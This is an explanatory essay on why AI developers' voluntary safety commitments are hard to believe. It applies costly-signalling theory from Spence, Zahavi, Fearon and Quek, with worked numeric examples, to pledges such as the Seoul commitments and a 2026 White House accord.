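# Costly signals and verification in AI developers' safety commitments

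## Why a safety promise by an AI developer is hard to believe

A safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to do or not do something to limit the risks of its systems. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have made many such commitments, most of them voluntary. They have promised to test models before release, guard them against theft and let outside experts examine them. These promises raise an older problem in economics and international relations, which is how someone with private information and an obvious motive to mislead can get others to believe a true statement.

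In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, had accepted a common set of safety commitments (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Under the most demanding clause, each company sets thresholds of intolerable risk and promises not to develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot find safeguards that keep the model below them.

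Suppose one of the sixteen companies trains a model, and its tests suggest the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The safeguards need another three months, but a rival will release a comparable model next week. An outsider who wants to know whether the company will wait has to rely on the company at nearly every step. The company defines the risk thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", and judges whether the remaining risk falls below them. It may later change its approach if it explains the change publicly. It may also withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Each of these provisions is defensible. For example, nobody should publish instructions for defeating a bioweapons safeguard. But together the provisions leave the outsider with little to check.

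According to Brundage in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, outsiders would need to be confident that the developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one, or lose its technology to thieves who would cause one. They would also need to be confident that its statements about risks, and about how people use its systems, are complete and accurate, that it has no present plan to do harm, and that if this changed, signs would appear early enough for others to act. This last requirement is probably the hardest to meet, because even an entirely honest developer has no evidence to offer about what its management will want in two years.

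### The forms that promises take

The White House pledges of July 2023 were eight voluntary commitments, ranging from adversarial testing to labelling AI-generated images. According to the text OpenAI published, the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues, and the pledges that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

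The Seoul commitments of 2024 added the promise not to release unsafe models and a duty to publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that ties specific model capabilities to specific safeguards. The UK government had described the same design in October 2023, with developers setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each, and being ready to pause if the safeguards were missing. Some companies already had such policies. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three of them. It found that they included conditions for halting development or deployment, but only an intention to explore outside or board oversight. More companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, published frameworks around the Paris summit of February 2025.

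The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump preferred to call it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Some of the work had yet to begin on 3 December, when *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month.

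### Three separate doubts

The outsider's doubt about the delayed model is really three doubts, and each calls for different evidence.

A safety promise is hard to believe because sincere and opportunistic developers can make the same one. A sincere developer would keep the promise even if that meant a real sacrifice, and an opportunistic one would not. Economists call a disposition that others cannot observe a "type". *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) includes this possibility in a mathematical model of a race between developers. Before they interact, the players may agree to act safely in every round, and the agreement stands only if all of them accept it. Some players accept and comply. Others refuse because they want to stay free to take risks. A third group accepts in order to exploit cautious players who will deal with others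 only under an agreement. The problem of hidden types is therefore hard to solve, because an agreement that reassures careful firms also attracts firms that want their rivals to be careful.

Even a sincere promise may be broken, because keeping it can become more expensive after the company has made it. Suppose a three-month delay costs $50 million while the company is comfortably ahead, and $2 billion once a rival is ready to launch (the figures are invented). A developer that would willingly pay the smaller sum may refuse to pay the larger. The division into two types is therefore a simplification, since even a sincere developer will keep its promise only up to some cost. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) describes how every company might prefer to release only safe systems, while many may still believe that doing so would let a competitor beat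 them to market.

Google's pledge on military AI shows how hard it is to tell whether a developer dropped a promise because its incentives changed or because it was never sincere. In 2018, after employees protested against a US military project called Maven, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes how Google took a $1.2 billion contract with Israel in 2021, which suggested a turn back towards national security work, and formally removed the pledge in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. The public record is consistent with the managers of 2018 having meant the pledge and their successors having had more to lose by keeping it, but also with the managers never having intended it to outlast the protests. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects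 that another kind of promise, voluntary information-sharing with the US government, will probably prove insufficient as transparency becomes more expensive.

A final reason for doubt is that a breach might go unnoticed. Four developers agreed at the Bletchley summit of 2023 to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. That shortfall was comparatively easy to discover because the institute knew what access it had received. Promises about a company's internal conduct are usually made to no one outside it, so outsiders may not notice if a developer cuts a two-week test to two days or shows its auditors a different model from the one that matters (a deception Brundage worries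 about). Brundage also points to Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a sign of how hard such checks can be even for cars, a far narrower technology.

Vague wording can hide a broken promise as effectively as secrecy can. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed twelve developers' frameworks, found commitments so vague that outsiders had difficulty determining whether a company had kept them. If a company promises "adequate" safeguards without defining the word, even an inspector with access to every company document cannot tell whether it broke the promise.

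Doubts about a developer's sincerity, changing incentives and hidden conduct have different remedies. A costly signal is an action whose cost lets observers infer what kind of actor the sender is or expect the sender to follow through. It addresses doubts about sincerity if only a sincere developer would find the action worthwhile. A commitment device addresses changing incentives by removing a later option or making it less attractive. Verification addresses hidden conduct by having outsiders gather evidence on whether the developer is keeping its commitment.

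Signals and commitment devices overlap somewhat. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to overpower them. It distinguishes conveying information about what a government wants from changing the government's choices so that it has no incentive, or no ability, to do harm. It argues that costly signals can do either. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals by what a sender would lose by backing down, which concerns incentives at least as much as information.

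The distinction is still useful in practice because a remedy for one doubt often does nothing for another. A large grant to safety researchers may reveal something about a company's priorities, but it doesn't show whether the company ran last month's tests. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the tests without knowing what it will do next year if it falls behind. A contractual penalty for skipping a test is useless if no outsider can tell that the company skipped it.

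### What belief is worth to a developer

A government that believes a developer can give it time and latitude. The 2023 pledges were a stopgap until regulation arrived, and a government that trusts such pledges has less reason to regulate quickly. According to Wildeford, companies know that backsliding may bring public anger and government action, though only if governments and the public are paying attention. Governments are also customers, and CNAS (2026) urged them to use their purchasing to show demand for safe and secure systems.

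Rivals can give something more valuable by showing restraint themselves. OpenAI argued in 2019 that developers are more likely to take precautions if they are confident that their competitors will do the same. If rivals believe a developer's promise, the race may therefore slow, making the promise easier to keep. Conversely, Brundage argues that when developers cannot show that they are being careful, the fear of losing out leads to more corner-cutting.

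A developer can win sales when customers believe its safety promises. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who assessed its safeguards and what the assessor left out. She heads a firm that sells such assessments, so she may overstate the demand for them. However, the signatories of the 2026 Accord did have buyers in mind. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the accord aims to increase confidence among companies, customers and the public.

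Investors supply a developer's capital, and they may have mixed feelings about its safety promises. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a share offering warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while laying out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. In the same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company would delay its own offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". An investor who believes a developer's safety promises can expect fewer accidents and lawsuits, but may also worry about a promise to withhold a finished model. A developer could therefore have reason to want regulators to believe the promise in full and shareholders to suspect an exception. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) raises the more general problem that one public signal can mean different things to different receivers.

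Employees who believe a developer give it their labour and cooperation. In 2018, Google's employees extracted a pledge from the company by withdrawing some of that cooperation. An opportunistic company would find it hard to mislead its staff, since some of them will see for themselves whether it keeps its word.

### Cheap talk, and when it informs

The more these audiences give to a developer they believe, the stronger its motive to make promises it doesn't mean. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the same to make whether or not it is true. Even an expensive publicity campaign for a safety policy is cheap talk if a company with no intention of following the policy would have paid the same amount. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a paper on international relations, attributes the problem to bluffing, because a person cannot credibly signal private information when others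 know that she has an incentive to misstate it.

A little probability makes this exact. Let $p$ be the probability that an observer assigns to the developer's being sincere before it speaks. A sincere developer makes the promise for certain, and an opportunistic one makes it with probability $q$. After the promise, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{sincere} \mid \text{promise}) = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}.$$

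If a promise brings rewards and an opportunist loses nothing extra by making it, every opportunist makes it. Then $q = 1$ and the formula returns $p$, so an observer who started at 40% stays at 40%. If half of the opportunists had stayed silent, the same promise would have raised the figure to about 57%. A promise is therefore informative only if some developers decline to make it. Rosenstock similarly observes that the content of a signal depends as much on the messages senders did not send as on the ones they did.

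Cheap talk can still inform when the speaker and listener want the same thing. In Rosenstock's simplest case, a sender sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails, a receiver does not, and both earn a reward if the receiver guesses correctly. The sender has no motive to lie, because it would lose its reward if the receiver guessed wrong. The two do not need to share a language at the start. With some feedback on which guesses succeed, they will settle on one of two possible codes, which work equally well.

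Some of what AI developers tell each other is fairly believable because they have little to gain by misleading each other. OpenAI's 2019 analysis mentions USB connectors, where a manufacturer gains little by departing from the standard because its product would fit almost nothing. A company's announcement that it will report its test results in a common format is believable for much the same reason. Warnings about new ways of getting round safeguards, which the companies agreed in 2023 to share, are probably believable too, at least where the same method threatens everyone's models.

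The promise to hold back a dangerous model is different, because the interests of the developer and its rivals overlap only in part. Sincere and opportunistic developers alike want their rivals to believe it. Rivals who believe it may also wait, which gives an opportunist more to gain by going ahead. OpenAI listed public commitment to a high standard of safety among the ways to build trust between competitors, along with openness about the resources a company puts into safety. The commitment alone seems weaker, since an opportunist can copy it without spending anything, whereas outsiders could in principle check the spending. Rosenstock argues more bluntly that explicit statements of commitment can signal ethical intent only where the actors who make them reliably behave accordingly.

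A company's announcement that it will not wait is easier to believe than a promise to wait, because it forfeits goodwill with regulators, staff and many customers. A careful company seldom has a reason to pretend to be reckless, unless it is courting an impatient investor. The obvious way to make a promise to wait more believable is to tie it to a sacrifice that an insincere company would refuse to make. Rosenstock also warns that sacrifices large enough to be credible might be incompatible with competitive success, so firms that make them could lose to firms that do not.

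## How a costly signal separates sincere developers from insincere ones

The conditions under which a sacrifice reveals sincerity come from research on hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) studied employers who choose among applicants without knowing how productive each will be. An applicant's claim to be productive is cheap talk, so Spence asked whether employers could learn more from the applicant's education, even if it taught nothing useful.

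In Spence's example, a member of Group I is worth 1 to the employer and a member of Group II is worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. Anyone can acquire it, but $y$ units cost a member of Group I $y$ and a member of Group II only $y/2$, counting time and effort as well as money.

Suppose the employer believes that everyone with at least $y^*$ units belongs to Group II and everyone else to Group I. It pays 2 to those who reach $y^*$ and 1 to the rest. Applicants then acquire either exactly $y^*$ units or none, because any other amount adds to the cost without raising the wage. Members of Group I prefer none if $1 > 2 - y^*$, and members of Group II prefer $y^*$ if $2 - y^*/2 > 1$. Both conditions hold when

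$$1 < y^* < 2.$$

With a standard in this range, the employer's belief proves correct, because the people who meet the standard are the productive ones. Game theorists call this outcome separating, because the groups behave differently and so reveal themselves. It depends on what Spence calls his critical assumption, that the signal costs less for more productive people. If education cost everyone the same, everyone would face the same choice and make it the same way.

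Raising the standard from 1.1 to 1.9 units of education doesn't help an employer sort applicants any better, but it requires Group II to get more education.

### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to a developer that delays a release to show that it is sincere. The numbers in this example are invented. Either type of developer gains 10 from being believed rather than taken for an opportunist. Each month of delay reduces a sincere developer's payoff by 2 and an opportunistic developer's by 4. Outsiders believe any developer that waits $d$ months.

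The sincere developer waits if $10 - 2d > 0$, so it will accept any delay under 5 months. The opportunist refuses if $10 - 4d < 0$, so it will reject any delay over 2.5 months. A delay between 2.5 and 5 months therefore separates the two. At three months, the sincere developer gains 4, while the opportunist would lose 2. A two-month delay would be too short because both types would gain from waiting, and a six-month delay would be too long because both would lose.

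More generally, let $V$ be the value of being believed and $c$ the monthly cost, with subscripts for the sincere ($S$) and opportunistic ($O$) types. A delay separates them if

$$\frac{V_O}{c_O} < d < \frac{V_S}{c_S}.$$

If the reward rises to 100, the separating range moves to between 25 and 50 months, and an opportunist who accepts the three-month delay that used to be a deterrent still comes out 88 ahead. Outsiders could in theory insist on a delay of more than two years, but by then the model would probably be obsolete. Spence describes a similar failure in which people can get only one unit of education or three. One unit is too little to deter Group I and three are too much for Group II, so education can't separate the groups even though it costs Group II less. A sacrifice that was convincing when the AI industry was small may therefore become worthwhile for insincere developers once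 contracts and share prices depend on it.

If a delay costs both developers the same, no length of delay can separate them, however large the reward. For example, if each month costs both developers 4, both will wait for up to 2.5 months and neither will wait longer.

The range of delays that separates the two developers can disappear even when their costs differ. An opportunist may gain more than a sincere developer from being believed if its rivals then wait. If being believed is worth 20 to the opportunist and 10 to the sincere developer, and each month of delay costs them 4 and 2 respectively, both will wait up to five months, so no delay separates them. A delay can also separate them when their costs are equal, if being believed brings something that only a careful company wants, such as job applications from safety researchers. If being believed is worth 6 to the opportunist and 10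 to the sincere developer, and each month costs both of them 4, delays of between 1.5 and 2.5 months separate them.

### Why a signal might cost an opportunist more

The difference between the costs of 2 and 4 is an assumption, and the argument depends on it. Anyone who treats a real delay as a signal has to explain why it would cost sincere and insincere developers different amounts.

A delay may separate sincere developers from opportunists because a sincere developer would use the extra months to finish safeguards it meant to build anyway. It would therefore have borne part of the cost even with nobody watching, whereas an opportunist gets nothing it values in return. But much of the cost of delay is lost sales, which depend on a company's commercial position. A sincere developer with the best product on the market may lose far more in a month than an opportunist whose model would have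 sold badly. A company short of computing power can also present an unavoidable delay as caution. Spence notes that the cost of a signal may vary with one kind of ability and not with another, so education might be informative to one employer but not to another. Similarly, a long delay may be better evidence that a developer is rich, or behind its competitors, than that it is sincere.

Testing a model costs sincere and opportunistic developers about the same in engineers and computers. After a bad result, a sincere developer has learned something it wanted to know, while an opportunist must either hold back the model or leave a record that it ignored a warning. That choice deters an opportunist only if someone else might see the record. If developers choose their own tests and keep the results to themselves, testing is no harder on an opportunist than on a sincere developer.

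Disclosure should hurt a company more if it has more to hide, although the loss of commercial secrets may hurt sincere and insincere developers equally. Rosenstock describes an easy way to avoid the extra harm. A company can advertise its product's good score on one measure and leave out poor scores on related ones, without saying anything false. This works because readers tend to assume that they have been told as much as they need to know. Unless readers treat the gaps as bad news, an insincere developer can publish as many pages as a sincere one and still omit the damaging results.

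Outsiders may also struggle to learn which signals to trust. Spence's employer hires many people, finds out how productive they are, and corrects its beliefs before hiring again. Outsiders watching AI have only a few companies to learn from, and they may never see a given company face a choice costly enough to reveal whether it is sincere. If they wrongly believe that a three-month delay indicates sincerity, they could go on believing it for years. However, Spence was modelling people who enter the market too seldom to build a reputation for honest signalling. AI developers make announcements often, so they have reputations to lose, and that risk may deter some of the false signals that signalling costs deter among job applicants.

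### When everyone signals, or no one does

A signal pools when sincere and insincere developers both send it or neither does. Much then depends on what outsiders think of a developer that does not send it. Suppose outsiders start out 40% confident that any given developer is sincere, and reward developers in proportion to their confidence, up to 10 for full confidence. A developer they have learned nothing about then receives 4.

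If outsiders draw no conclusion from a failure to wait, a developer can collect that 4 without waiting. A four-month delay would earn the sincere developer only $10 - 8 = 2$, so neither it nor the opportunist waits. The same delay would separate the two types if outsiders assumed that any developer that did not wait was an opportunist. In Spence's job-market model, the equivalent outcome is that nobody acquires education, so the employer never sees evidence that its beliefs are wrong.

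In the opposite outcome, every developer signals. Suppose outsiders treat a developer that does not wait as an opportunist but regard waiting as normal, so a developer that waits stays at 40% and receives 4. Both types will then accept any delay shorter than a month. A two-week pause leaves the sincere developer with 3 and the opportunist with 2, and outsiders learn nothing. Spence points out that a job requirement can persist in this way while conveying no information. The Seoul commitments may have worked like this, since companies gave up little by accepting them and a refusal would have stood out. A universal requirement can still be useful, because two weeks of testing might catch a dangerous model whatever the company's motives.

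Sincere developers do not always gain from a custom of costly signalling. In the worked example, the shortest delay that separates the types leaves the sincere developer with a payoff of just under 5, which is better than the 4 it would receive if outsiders were 40% confident that it was sincere, but worse than the 6 it would receive if they were 60% confident. Spence's general condition is that the better group can gain from signalling only if the other group's share of the population exceeds the ratio of the two groups' costs, which here is 2 to 4, or one half. Sincere developers therefore have reason to want costly signals when they think most of their competitors are opportunists, and to resent them when trust is already high.

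Some signals also pay for themselves. Safety testing, for example, may improve a product or help to sell it. Spence warns that if education raises productivity enough relative to its cost, everyone will invest heavily in education and it may stop working as a signal. Suppose that each extra month of testing costs one developer 2 and the other 4, as before, but also brings each of them 5 in sales. Both now profit from testing and will do it even if no one observes it.

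A smaller commercial gain need not ruin the signal. If each month of testing brings in 3, the sincere developer makes a net profit of 1 a month and the opportunist still loses 1. The opportunist will therefore accept up to ten months of testing in order to be believed. A longer programme separates the two, and the sincere developer profits from it. A safety measure can therefore work as a signal even if the company profits from it, as long as an opportunist would not.

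### Does an honest signal have to be wasteful?

Biologists have argued for decades about what makes a costly signal reliable. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace the dispute to Amotz Zahavi, who in 1975 tried to explain ornaments such as the peacock's train. Zahavi proposed that the train is a reliable signal because it is a burden. Only a strong male can carry it and survive, so a female that prefers long trains chooses a mate whose strength has been tested. He later put more weight on waste, arguing that an animal proves it has plenty by wasting some. If this "handicap principle" held for companies, outsiders should be impressed by how much money a developer wastes.

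Early mathematical models did not support the idea, and Richard Dawkins objected that by the same logic evolution should favour males with one leg and one eye. Opinion changed in 1990, when Alan Grafen published a model in which each male adjusts his display to his own quality and the same display is more costly for weaker males. The displays in this model were both honest and costly, and Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right. Dawkins and another prominent sceptic, John Maynard Smith, changed their minds.

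Penn and Számadó think Grafen's model is sound but that he misinterpreted it. They find it nearly identical to Spence's and note that its equations concern marginal costs, meaning the extra cost of displaying a little more. A weak male is honest because exaggerating would cost him more than he would gain. The total cost of an honest male's display does not keep him honest, and it is not wasted, because the display attracts mates.

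An earlier model by Enquist, which Penn and Számadó describe, shows how signals can be honest without being costly. Two animals compete for food, and neither knows how strong the other is. Each can signal "strong" or "weak", and neither signal is costly to give. A weak animal that pretends to be strong will scare off other weak animals, but sooner or later will have to fight a strong one. If that fight would harm it more than the bluff gains, weak animals signal truthfully.

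Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, give a general proof. A sender of quality $q$ wants some amount $z$ of a resource that a receiver controls, such as food that a parent brings to a chick. Let $\hat z$ be the amount the receiver would choose to give if it knew $q$. The sender might do best with more than that, which is its motive to exaggerate. Honesty is stable only if some trade-off changes the sender's payoffs so that they peak at $\hat z$. Where this trade-off adds to or subtracts from the sender's benefit $B$, their result implies that the sender's total payoff near $\hat z$ is

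$$w(z) = B(\hat z) + D(q) - \varepsilon\,(z - \hat z)^2 + \dots, \qquad \varepsilon > 0.$$

$D(q)$ is what the sender gains or loses by signalling honestly, and $\varepsilon$ sets how quickly its payoff falls as it moves away from honesty. Since $D(q)$ is the same whatever amount the sender asks for, it doesn't affect whether the sender gains by exaggerating. $D(q)$ can be a loss, zero or even a gain, as it was for the developer that made money from ten months of testing. The mathematics is more complicated when benefits and trade-offs are multiplied instead of added, but honest signals can still bring the sender no loss, or even a gain.

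An outsider should therefore look for what an insincere developer would lose by sending the same signal. In the worked example, the sincere developer had to give up at least 5 to prove itself by waiting. Suppose instead that it would lose nothing by inviting inspectors, while an opportunist who invited them would lose 12 because of what they found. Being believed is worth only 10, so only the sincere developer would invite them. In Enquist's contest, strong animals punish bluffers by fighting back. An opportunistic developer faces no such automatic penalty, so the inspectors would have to be able to find what it was hiding, and someone would have to act on what they found.

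These proofs describe an honest arrangement that already exists and, as Számadó and colleagues acknowledge, do not explain how it could arise. A population may instead settle into an arrangement where some senders lie. Evidence from animals does at least count against the idea that honest signals must be wasteful. For example, peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones.

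### Beneficence signalling and the problem of imitation

Rosenstock (2023) applies this literature to AI, using the term "beneficence signalling" for all the ways developers can express that their technology, and how they develop it, will be good for society. The paper offers a conceptual framework and no new data. Its definition also includes actions that a developer doesn't intend as signals. For example, employees may learn more about a company's priorities from how it treated the engineer who delayed the last launch than from its published principles.

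Rosenstock suspects that asking how to make commitments credible may be the wrong approach, because whoever demands a commitment has to arrange the rewards so that nobody can collect them without keeping it. Looking for general evidence of trustworthiness in a company's behavior could be more useful. This seems right, but commitments are still needed, because good conduct last year is weak evidence about a decision that no company has yet faced, such as whether to withhold a model worth billions.

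The best evidence would be behaviour that is hard to fake. Some gazelles leap high when they see a predator, which a slow or sick gazelle would struggle to do. A poisonous frog's bright colours are easier to copy, and some harmless frogs do copy them. Rosenstock treats a signal's cost and the difficulty of faking it as much the same thing. In an earlier model by Rosenstock and O'Connor, players could apologise after failing to cooperate. Cooperation could evolve if apologies were either costly or hard to fake, provided that players met repeatedly and some risked accepting apologies at the start.

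A reliable signal may not stay reliable once people reward it. Rosenstock cites the British colonial officials in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras and so encouraged people to breed them. If governments awarded contracts on the basis of a safety score, developers would look for cheaper ways to raise the score, including ways that did nothing for safety. In the worked example, the opportunist's monthly cost would fall from 4 towards 2, narrowing the separating range until it disappears. Rosenstock's suggestions include using a variety of measures, since one test is easier to game than several different ones.

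### Warnings between rival laboratories

Developers may also need to convince each other that a danger is real. This is a different problem, because they need to convey evidence about the world rather than their own character. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines it with two competing laboratories. Each has a private system for detecting signs of danger, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that receives a warning has reason to doubt it, because its rival would benefit if it slowed down.

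The paper calls its first result a hysteresis trap. Hysteresis means a system's present state depends on its past, as with a door that takes a hard push to open and then stays open. In the model, the laboratories are so afraid of losing their position in the race that they require too high a level of risk before they will act. As a result, even compelling warnings fail to produce coordinated action.

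The second result is that a laboratory can damage trust in shared evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. A simple calculation, separate from the paper's model, shows how this could make even a true warning easier to ignore. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of model is dangerous. A test raises the alarm 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and 20% of the time if it is safe. One honestly reported alarm should raise the rival's estimate to about 31%. But if the rival suspects that the laboratory ran five independent tests and reported only an alarming one, its estimate should rise only to about 14%, because five tests of a safe model will produce at least one false alarm about two-thirds of the time.

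According to the paper, a warning is most credible when rivals are close to being able to verify the evidence. One likely reason is that they would soon catch an exaggeration, which would hurt the laboratory that made it, as bluffing hurts the bluffer in Enquist's contest. If so, the leading laboratory has a problem, because it will probably be the first to see a new danger, when its rivals are furthest from being able to check. It could give them access to the model or the test, but that might also reduce its lead.

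Developers who believe the danger is real might still not slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes almost everything and a "warning shot", a limited disaster, makes the danger plain. No developer could dismiss the disaster as a rival's trick. In the model, it still does little to reduce the pressure to deploy first, and a developer with certain beliefs about its rival would speed up. The disaster slows the race only if it changes what developers stand to gain or lose, for example if they become liable for the harm they cause.

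## When the cost falls: four kinds of costly signal

A developer that is liable for harm its models cause pays only if something goes wrong, while one that delays a release bears the cost of the delay whatever it does afterwards. Both costs can make a promise more believable. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished these two kinds of cost in 1997, in work on how governments convince each other that they are willing to fight.

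In Fearon's terms, a government sinks costs when it does something expensive that doesn't change how attractive fighting is, relative to giving way, if a rival challenges it. Burning money would be the purest example. A government ties its hands when it does something that costs it something only if it backs down when a rival challenges it. The usual example is a public vow to defend an ally, because a leader who then abandons the ally will look weak or dishonest. Spence had drawn a similar distinction for markets in 1976, between costs that a seller bears whatever the buyer does and contracts, such as warranties, whose terms depend on what the buyer later finds out about the product.

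Kai Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, points out that Fearon's two kinds of signal differ in two respects. A sunk cost comes at the start and does not depend on what the sender does later, while a tied-hands cost comes later and does depend on it. Fearon did not name the other two combinations, which Quek calls instalment costs and reducible costs.

Quek defines sunk costs as costs paid in the present and "incurred regardless of whether the signaler fulfills the threat". Tied-hands costs lie in the future and are "only incurred if the signaler does not fulfill the threat". Instalment costs are "fixed costs that will be incurred in the future". Reducible costs have already been paid but "can be offset in the future contingent on the signaler's action". He writes mostly about threats, but the definitions apply equally well to promises.

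| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | What it reveals | Does it change the later choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At the start | No | That being believed was worth the price. This shows sincerity only if an opportunist would have refused to pay | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, once or repeatedly | No | The same, with new evidence whenever the sender makes a payment it could have skipped | No |
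| Tied hands | Later, if at all | Yes, a breach triggers it | That the sender expects to keep the commitment, or to escape the penalty | Yes, breaking the commitment becomes more expensive |
| Reducible cost | At the start | Yes, keeping the commitment offsets it | That the sender expects to earn the cost back | Yes, keeping the commitment becomes cheaper or more rewarding |

Real signals usually mix these costs. When the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an instalment cost. Quek estimates the maintenance at about $260 million a year for a typical NATO base. When the government announces the base, however, it has not yet spent anything on it. The same is true of a developer that announces a five-year budget for safety research or pledges a share of its computing power.

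With instalment costs, unlike sunk costs, the sender may stop paying. Quek distinguishes instalments the sender can escape from those it cannot, such as the upkeep of something that would cost more to dismantle than to maintain. If outsiders think a developer might drop its research budget in the second year, they will discount the whole announcement, and the developer may need to tie its hands to make the budget believable.

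### A cost of 10 in each of its four forms

Suppose a developer has promised to withhold any model that fails a certain safety test. A model fails, and withholding it would cost the company 8 in profit (all figures here are invented). With nothing else at stake, a company that cares only about profit releases the model. Whether a cost of 10 changes that decision depends on the kind of cost.

If the company gave 10 to a university laboratory when it made the promise, it has spent that money whether or not it releases the model. It ends up 18 worse off if it withholds the model and 10 worse off if it releases it, so it still does better by 8 if it releases. If it instead signed an unbreakable contract to give the laboratory 2 a year for five years, the totals are the same, ignoring interest.

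If the company instead agreed to pay a penalty of 10 for breaking the promise, withholding costs it 8 and releasing costs it 10, so it withholds. It also withholds if it placed a deposit of 10 with a third party and gets it back only by keeping the promise. The totals are the same in both cases, but someone has to collect the penalty from a company that may resist, whereas the third party already holds the deposit. The drawback is that the company can't use that money in the meantime.

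The part of the deposit that comes back is what affects the decision. If the third party returns only 6 of the 10, withholding costs the company $10 - 6 + 8 = 12$ and releasing costs it 10, so it releases. In general, let $K$ be the cost of keeping the promise, $P$ the penalty for breaking it and $R$ the refund for keeping it. A company that cares only about money keeps its promise if

$$K < P + R.$$

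Sunk costs and unavoidable instalments do not appear in this condition, because the company pays them in either case.

### What a sunk investment can and cannot do

A sunk investment can still reveal the company's type if it meets Spence's condition. The gift to the laboratory might meet it if only a sincere company would want the research. Outsiders can then expect the company to keep its promise because of the kind of company it is, but the gift itself gives the company no reason to do so. If $K$ later rises from 8 to 80, or new managers take over, the gift is still good evidence of what the company was like when it gave the money, but the company may have changed since then.

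An investment that makes the promise cheaper to keep does affect the later choice. Suppose the company spends the 10 on its own testing facilities, which let it find and fix the fault sooner and so reduce the cost of withholding the model from 8 to 3. Releasing the model would still save the company 3, but a penalty of 5 would now be enough to stop it. Before the investment, that penalty would have been too small. In Quek's terms this is a reducible cost, since the company recovers part of what it spent only if it keeps its word.

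Quek describes three ways a government can offset the cost of carrying out a threat to fight, and each has a rough equivalent for a developer. A government can cover part of the cost in advance by buying weapons it would need in a war, as a developer might by building safeguards before it has a model that needs them. A government can also spend money on something that would make war less damaging, such as bomb shelters. Similarly, a developer could avoid promising customers a launch date, so that a delay would not breach a contract. Finally, a government that raises taxes for defence may be unpopular until war breaks out and the spending turns out to be justified. A developer that investors criticise for overspending on safety might likewise be vindicated by a dangerous test result.

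Such preparations can persuade an opponent even when they do little to win a war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced that he was evacuating the families of personnel at the US base at Guantánamo Bay. Soviet military intelligence also reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties, and Khrushchev read that report shortly before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement. He received other alarming intelligence that day, including news that US forces had gone on high alert, so nobody can say how much the hospital report influenced him.

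Testing facilities are a weaker signal if they also speed up ordinary product development, because an opportunist then recovers the money without keeping any promise. Some investments even make a promise harder to keep. In a footnote, Quek mentions an inverse form of reducible cost, which raises the cost of carrying out a threat. A developer that borrows heavily to build data centres may be in this position, because the interest makes every month without a new product harder to afford.

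### Do observers respond to the four costs?

Quek tested the four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited online in December 2017. All of them read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless it withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek assigned each person at random to one kind of cost and to one of three amounts, 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". For example, some people in the sunk-cost experiment read that X had paid a cost of 10 and could not recover it whatever it did. In the reducible-cost experiment, X would get the full amount back if it carried out its threat. Everyone then rated how likely X was to do so, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

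| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more believable only when the cost was reducible. For the other three kinds, a cost of 2 did no better than a cost of 0. The averages were slightly lower at 2, but chance could explain the difference. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve, and the participants may have reasoned this way, since they could see that X had chosen a cost of 2 when it could have chosen 10. If the same holds for AI companies, a developer that makes a token gift to safety research might gain nothing by it.

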